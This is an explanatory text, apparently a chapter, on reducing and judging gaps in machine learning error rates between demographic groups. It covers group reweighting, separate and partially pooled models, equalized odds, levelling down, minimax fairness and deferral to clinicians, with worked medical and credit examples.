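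The researchers repeated the experiment with digits, celebrity photographs and online comments. In each dataset, one attribute, such as sex in the X-rays, divided the data into groups for which the shortcut was more or less reliable. The table compares results between those groups, averaged over resampling and group DRO.

| How the researchers grouped the training data | Accuracy, worse-served group | Gap |
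|---|---|---|
| Not at all (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| By the attribute with the gap | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| At random | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| By outcome and shortcut | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| By outcome, shortcut and attribute | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Across four methods and four data sets, grouping by the attribute with the gap lowered overall performance on the test data in 10 of 16 experiments. The loss was small, and grouping at random did about as badly, which suggests that the training methods themselves caused it. Resampling and group DRO still beat ordinary training when more than a tenth of the labels for outcome and shortcut were wrong, so the developer does not need perfect records of the cause of the gap.

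Alloula and colleagues tested shortcuts in these experiments, not groups with too few examples. But the two problems can look the same when a model is evaluated by group. For example, weighting by sex would probably not have addressed the cause of the gaps for collapsed lungs described earlier, where networks had learned to look for chest drains.

### A separate model for each group

Weighting helps a shared model compromise between groups, but some groups need different models. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example. In one group, everyone with a positive value of some feature has the outcome and nobody else does. In the other group, the reverse is true. A linear model gives the feature a single weight, so it cannot be right more than half the time in both groups, even if group membership is another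 feature. A separate linear model for each group would make no mistakes.

Dwork and colleagues define the "cost of coupling" as the most that average loss could fall, in any possible population, if each group had its own model instead of sharing one. They prove that it is at least 0.25 for linear models and for decision trees of limited size, which is 25 percentage points of error for yes-or-no predictions. This figure is for the worst-case population, and a single model that is flexible enough can learn a different rule for each group.

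But each separate model learns from fewer cases, as in the basketball example. With 50 patients from B, the hospital's model added 0.12 to B's squared error with shared slopes and about 1.1 without them. A separate model would therefore help B only if A's slopes were wrong enough for B to add about 1 to its error. In preliminary tests, Chen and colleagues found that separate classifiers increased the error of both groups. They attributed this to the smaller samples but gave no figures.

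Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, propose two conditions for splitting a model. Each group must do at least as well with its own model as with the pooled one, and at least as well as it would with any other group's model. Otherwise most people in the group would have a reason to hide or misreport their membership. The conditions apply to new cases, where a model that looked better in training may turn out worse. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, both conditions hold if each group has at least

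(64 ln H + 4 ln(2G²/δ))/ε²

examples, where H is the number of models the developer could choose from, G is the number of groups, and ε is the smallest advantage of a group's own model on the training data. For 1,000 possible models, two groups, a δ of 0.05 and an advantage of five percentage points, that comes to about 185,000 people per group. The guarantee is very cautious, and far fewer people will often be enough.

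Ustun and colleagues split the data by one attribute at a time and test each candidate set of models on held-out cases. Their method can, for example, give young men and old men separate models while keeping one model for all women. On five data sets, it never assigned a group a model that did significantly worse for that group on test data than the pooled model or another group's model. Fitting a separate logistic regression for every combination of attributes did so on three of the five. On sleep apnoea data with six groups, the method produced only two models, and accuracy rose by 30.8 percentage points in the group that gained most.

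The test on held-out cases is the weak point, because it rejects a split only when there is significant evidence of harm, and data from 30 people rarely provide that evidence. For a very small group, it would be safer to keep the pooled model until there is evidence that a separate one is better.

Using separate models also requires knowing each person's group at the time of prediction, which the law can forbid. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) describes an algorithm that, without demographic data, divides the population into parts and trains a classifier for each. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm was more accurate and fairer than methods that had demographic data. These parts may not match the groups that a hospital or regulator cares about, so evaluating the algorithm by group still requires group labels.

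### Borrowing from the larger group

There are compromises between one shared model and two separate ones. Dwork and colleagues train B's model on everyone but multiply the loss on examples from A by a number θ between 0 and 1. At θ = 0, B has a fully separate model, and at θ = 1 the groups are pooled.

The simplest case is a model that estimates B's average length of stay from 50 patients in B and 950 in A. Stays have a variance of 4 in both groups. The table gives the expected squared error of the estimate.

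| True difference between the groups' averages | B only (θ = 0) | Partly pooled (θ = 0.1) | Fully pooled (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.080 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| 0.2 days | 0.080 | 0.028 | 0.040 |
| 1 day | 0.080 | 0.441 | 0.907 |

As with synthetic patients, using A's data helps only if the groups are similar. If they differ by a day, giving A's patients even a tenth of their usual weight does harm, because A has 19 times as many patients. The developer rarely knows the true difference, so Dwork and colleagues choose θ by cross-validation, which becomes unreliable when B has very few examples.

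They tested this on 47 public data sets, using an arbitrary yes-or-no feature to define the groups. Their method did better than a single linear model much more often than it did worse. Without the borrowed examples, separate models did clearly worse than a shared model on some data sets. Most of the groups were not demographic, so the results show that borrowing can work but not how much real minorities would gain.

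Partial pooling achieves something similar by adjusting the model's weights. Each group has its own, but training penalises their distance from a common set:

total loss + λ Σ (group's weight − common weight)².

A λ of zero gives separate models and a very large λ gives one shared model. With values in between, groups with few examples stay close to the common weights, and large groups can depart from them. Evaluators use the same shrinkage for the scores of small groups. Suppose each year of age adds 0.10 days to a stay overall, but 0.50 days among B's 50 patients, with a standard error of 0.20. If slopes typically differ between groups by 0.10, B's estimate should move only a fifth of the way from 0.10 to 0.50, to 0.18, because 0.10²/(0.10² + 0.20²) = 0.2. The shared slopes and separate intercepts in the hospital example are a simpler version, in which the developer decides in advance what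 the groups have in common.

### Large pre-trained models

Transfer can also come from outside the data set, when training starts from a network pre-trained on millions of other examples. Tan and colleagues found that this often improved accuracy without harming the disadvantaged group. Pre-training can also make the mix of groups in later training matter less, since *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* found that some groups gain nothing from more of their own examples at that stage.

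But size alone does not reliably close gaps. Tan and colleagues also tested models from 2024 and 2025 that answer questions about images, without training them on the tasks. The table gives averages over the five tasks in the earlier table that are not about skin cancer.

| Model family | Size (billions of parameters) | Accuracy, worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7 | 66.1% | 3.9 points |
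| LLaVA-1.6 | 34 | 66.9% | 7.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 | 75.7% | 2.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72 | 76.3% | 3.4 points |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 61.6% | 10.5 points |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 74.4% | 3.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 | 11 | 69.3% | 10.1 points |
| Llama 3.2 | 90 | 70.5% | 11.1 points |

The larger model in every family performed better on the worst group, but the gap narrowed only for Gemma. The choice of family generally mattered more than size.

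The large models had mixed results compared with the small networks trained for each task. In labelling a person's sex, the largest Gemma model was right for 96.9% of people in the racial group where it did worst, against 91.8% for the small network with ordinary training. In labelling wavy hair, it was right for only 72.2% of people of the sex where it did worse, against 83.8% for the small network. The gap on wavy hair partly reflects how the people who labelled the photographs defined "wavy". The small network could learn that definition from its training examples, but the large model had to label the photographs without it.

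## Forcing equal error rates, and whether equality is the right aim

Better data and different training can narrow a gap, but they do not guarantee that it closes. A developer who needs that guarantee can require equal error rates across groups, either during training or afterwards, when choosing the cut-offs that turn scores into decisions.

### Penalties and separate cut-offs

Training can penalise unequal error rates by adding a multiple of the gap between groups to the average loss, as in the decision trees for incomplete records. This penalty depends only on the size of the gap. If the error is 10% in group A and 20% in group B, lowering B's error to 15% halves the gap, and so does raising A's to 15%. The average loss is the only part of the objective that is lower when B's error falls than when A's rises. If B's error is hard to reduce, training can raise A's instead.

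Hardt and colleagues adjust a finished model instead. Moving a group's cut-off on the score lowers one of its two error rates and raises the other. If only one rate has to match, a separate cut-off for each group is enough. Equalized odds requires both rates to match, which separate cut-offs usually cannot achieve when the score predicts one group better. The developer then gives the better-predicted group two cut-offs, accepts everyone above the upper one, rejects everyone below the lower one, and decides at random in between. The random decisions add mistakes until the group's error rates match the other group's.

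The worst-predicted group therefore sets the limit for everyone. Hardt and colleagues illustrated this with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, assuming a lender profits from lending to people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single cut-off for all races earned 99.3% of the highest possible profit. Accepting an equal share of each race's non-defaulters earned 92.8%, and equalized odds earned 80.2%. Equalized odds also made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters of every race.

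Some gaps can be closed without this sacrifice. If a score separates ill people from healthy ones equally well in both groups but runs lower in one, using a different cut-off for each group can equalise both error rates without random decisions. This may have been nearly true of the intensive care model with group-average imputation, which still ranked Black patients about as well as before. But separate cut-offs, like separate models, require knowing each person's group, which the law can forbid.

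### An example with unequal noise

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients from each group, half of whom are ill, and records only the result of one blood test. In group A, the test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. In group B, the figures are 80% and 20%. No rule based on this test can lower one of B's error rates without raising the other, so B cannot match A on both.

| Rule | A: illnesses missed | A: false alarms | B: illnesses missed | B: false alarms | All mistakes |
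|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the test | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Both error rates equal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Equal false negative rates, fewest mistakes | 100 | 44 | 100 | 100 | 344 |
| Equal false negative rates, by flagging more of B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 300 | 450 |
| At most 15% of illnesses missed in each group | 50 | 50 | 75 | 200 | 375 |

To equalise both rates, the clinic has to reverse one in eight of A's test results at random, which doubles A's mistakes without reducing B's.

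To equalise only the false negative rates, the clinic could treat half of B's negative results as positive, which would find 50 more ill people in B but cause 200 more false alarms. Or it could ignore one in nine of A's positive results, which would miss 50 more ill people in A. The second option results in fewer mistakes in total, so software designed to find the most accurate model with equal false negative rates would select it.

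Equalising error rates partly by making predictions worse for the better-served group is called levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) explains why it is so common. An equality constraint requires two rates to match but doesn't set their value, and developers usually choose the value that maximises accuracy. Accuracy falls least when the model changes the predictions it is least sure about. Both groups have such predictions, so closing the gap often means worsening one group's rate as well as improving the other's. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example from Fairlearn, a popular toolkit, on the Adult data with slightly more flexible models, it brought the true positive rates of men and women together partly by lowering the men's. Developers often report only overall accuracy and the size of the gap, which do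 not show whose predictions got worse.

### Evidence from images and census data

With neural networks, forcing equality can be worse than levelling down, because predictions can get worse for both groups. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested existing methods for reducing gaps on photographs of celebrities. Averaged over 13 labels, the methods lowered accuracy for both sexes. All but one also lowered the true positive rate, even though success was often measured by how similar that rate was in the two groups.

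Like reweighting, a penalty on the training gap can have little effect in a large network, because the network already fits almost every training image. The researchers argue that the gap on new images therefore comes mainly from variance. A method that does not reduce variance can still shrink the gap by making the network worse, since a network that guesses at random has equal error rates across groups.

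Zietlow and colleagues avoided this with a version of SMOTE that blends several similar training images into new ones. With 10,000 real images and 32 labels, accuracy for the worse-served sex rose from 85.7% to 85.9%, and overall accuracy also rose. The gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so a developer who looked only at that gap would have rejected the method. The benefit was modest. In another test, the blended images alone raised the worse-served sex's accuracy from 89.2% to 89.6%, while RandAugment, which changes images at random, raised it to 90.2%.

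Some trade-offs remained when the researchers divided people by both sex and label. Unlike the penalties, generating extra examples for whichever group was doing worst improved that group's accuracy. With 160,000 images, it rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, but overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, found the same problem in medicine. They gradually increased the weight on three penalties for unequal error rates. The gaps went to zero at high weights, but by then the models ranked patients less well in every group and gave less accurate probabilities. No group gained on one measure without losing on another, at any weight. Methods designed to help the worst-served group, including group DRO, did no better than balancing the training data.

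Those X-ray results depend on labels from error-prone software, as do the earlier studies of men and women. A previous check of the software's "no finding" label on one of the two collections gave an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of only 54.3 out of 100. A model with equal error rates across groups when measured against these labels may still have unequal rates when measured against patients' true conditions.

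Newer results are similar. In the seven-task comparison by Tan and colleagues, a penalty on group differences lowered accuracy for both groups on five tasks, though it often reduced the differences it targeted. On the wavy-hair task, a score for equal error rates rose from 81.9 to 93.9 out of 100, while accuracy fell from 83.8% to 83.2% for the worse-served sex and from 90.5% to 89.1% for the other. On two tasks, the accuracy gap between groups widened.

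Of 13 methods, only RandAugment harmed neither group on any task. A method that trains a network to represent images with the same label similarly, regardless of group, helped both groups on four tasks and hurt both on two. Levelling down is therefore a risk of particular methods, and a developer can detect it by comparing each group's error with the same group's error under an ordinary model.

Separate cut-offs also did badly in Tomar's audits on census data. Cut-offs chosen for equalized odds reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, fell by less, 5.7 points overall and 3.2 for the worst-served group. But few auditors would recommend such a model. When the cut-offs narrowed a gap by race or sex, accuracy was within one point of the ordinary model's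 in only 1.7% of cases.

*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) points out that penalties and constraints often produce a model that could do better for one group without harming any other. It proposes searching only among models that can't be improved in this way, and choosing the one that scores best on the developer's measure of fairness. In its experiments, this method scored better on that measure than existing methods.

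The problem also occurs outside the laboratory. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested a system Meta used to comply with a legal settlement. The system reduced the differences between groups that the settlement measured, but it raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The study concerns access to ads rather than prediction error, but the settlement had the same weakness as a penalty on the error gap, because Meta could comply by reducing everyone's access.

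### Is a gap wrong in itself?

Someone who believes in strict equality can accept all this evidence and still want the gap closed. On this view, nobody has done anything to deserve a higher chance of a wrong prediction, so a gap is unfair even if closing it helps no one directly.

A more practical argument for equality is that requiring it can encourage better data collection. Hardt and colleagues observe that a lender maximising profit may not find it worthwhile to learn how to assess a small group. If the law requires equal error rates, poor predictions for that group reduce the lender's profit on everyone, which gives the lender a reason to improve its data. This works when the decision maker bears the loss, but in the clinic the harm would fall on ill patients in group A. Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting cut-offs only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

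The case for equality is also stronger when people compete for something scarce. If a college measures ability more precisely in group A than in group B, the ablest applicants from A take places that equally able applicants from B might have had. Reducing A's advantage then frees some of those places for B. In cancer screening, however, making detection less accurate for A does not help B, because detecting cancer in one patient does not take a diagnosis away from another.

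Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can serve as a protest. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry. A developer might similarly withhold good performance from the largest group of customers until a product works for everyone. But levelling down can also protect an injustice. Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools when ordered to desegregate them, so Black residents were treated equally but still had no public pool to use. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971.

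### Helping the worst-served group

Minimax fairness requires only that the worst-served group's error be as low as possible. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) adds the condition that no other model would lower one group's error without raising another's. The worst-served group has the same 20% error whether the clinic follows the test or equalises both error rates. The added condition rules out equalising, because it harms A without helping the worst-served group.

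The case against strict equality is that every group does at least as well under the minimax model as under any model with equal errors. Let m be the lowest worst-group error that any available model can achieve. In the minimax model, no group's error is above m. A model with equal errors has the same error e in every group, so its worst-group error is e, which cannot be less than m. Martinez and colleagues leave it to policymakers whether to make the better predictions worse afterwards to close the remaining gap.

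The argument shows that minimax is never worse for any group than equality of the same error measure, but not that it is the best aim. As the group DRO example showed, a small improvement for the worst-served group can make results much worse for another group. Minimax fairness ignores both the size of that loss and the size of the groups. Zhang and colleagues favour it over equal error rates in clinical work, but they also want developers to investigate what caused the gap.

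Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum standard for every group instead. If the standard is that no group may have more than 15% of its illnesses missed, the clinic has to treat a quarter of B's negative results as positive. That finds 25 more ill people and causes 100 more false alarms, all in B, while A's predictions stay the same. Making A's predictions worse would not help meet the standard.

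Someone still has to choose the standard and decide how many false alarms are acceptable. A minimum detection rate is not enough by itself, because a useless model that flags everyone as ill would meet it. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that raising performance for the worse-off group usually lowers overall accuracy more than ordinary equality constraints do. They demonstrated their rule on the training set of the Adult data, so their results show how it behaves but not how well it would work on new people.

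### Whether noise excuses a gap

Others argue that a gap due to noise is not a fault in the model. If a model uses all the recorded information well, they say, its remaining mistakes reflect uncertainty in the world. For example, a forecaster does not wrong men's basketball teams just because their games are harder to predict. Pfohl and colleagues showed that even the best possible model for every group will generally have unequal errors across groups.

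But noise depends on which features someone chose to record. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of pulse oximeters, which overestimated blood oxygen in patients from ethnic minorities and delayed their treatment for COVID-19. Even the best possible model trained on those readings could repeat the device's errors. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, erasing women's features lowered the highest accuracy any model could reach with equal error rates, although nothing about the women themselves had changed.

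A noise gap can therefore be evidence of neglect, but not proof. It may exist because nobody bothered to develop a test that works for group B, or because B's illness is harder to detect with any known test. To find out which, we need to know what else the clinic could measure and what that would cost. If a new test worked as well in B as the old one does in A, the clinic's mistakes would fall from 300 to 200 and the gap would close. Reversing A's results would also close the gap, but the clinic would learn nothing new about B.

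### Leaving the decision to a person

When a model serves a group badly and nobody can improve it soon, a hospital can decide not to use it for that group. Zietlow and colleagues recommend deploying a model only if its worst-group error is low enough. Applying that rule requires comparing the model's errors with those of the alternative. The clinic's test is wrong for 200 of B's 1,000 patients. Having doctors examine all 1,000 instead would prevent 50 mistakes if the doctors were wrong for 150, but cause 50 more if they were wrong for 250.

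A doctor who reads only the same test result faces the same noise as the model. Deferring to a person helps when that person can find out something new, for example by examining the patient or ordering a scan. It also takes time, about 333 hours for 1,000 examinations of 20 minutes each. If the hospital pays for extra staff, it bears the cost and has a reason to improve the model. If it does not, patients in group B wait longer while those in group A get an immediate answer.

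The hospital could instead send a case to a doctor only when the model's confidence is low, which does not require knowing anyone's group. The burden can still be unequal. Suppose 5% of the model's predictions are wrong in each group, but it makes no prediction for 10% of A and 40% of B. An evaluation of its predictions alone would show no gap, although B's patients are four times as likely to be sent to a doctor. The hospital should measure errors and waiting times for all patients in each group, including those for whom the model makes no prediction.
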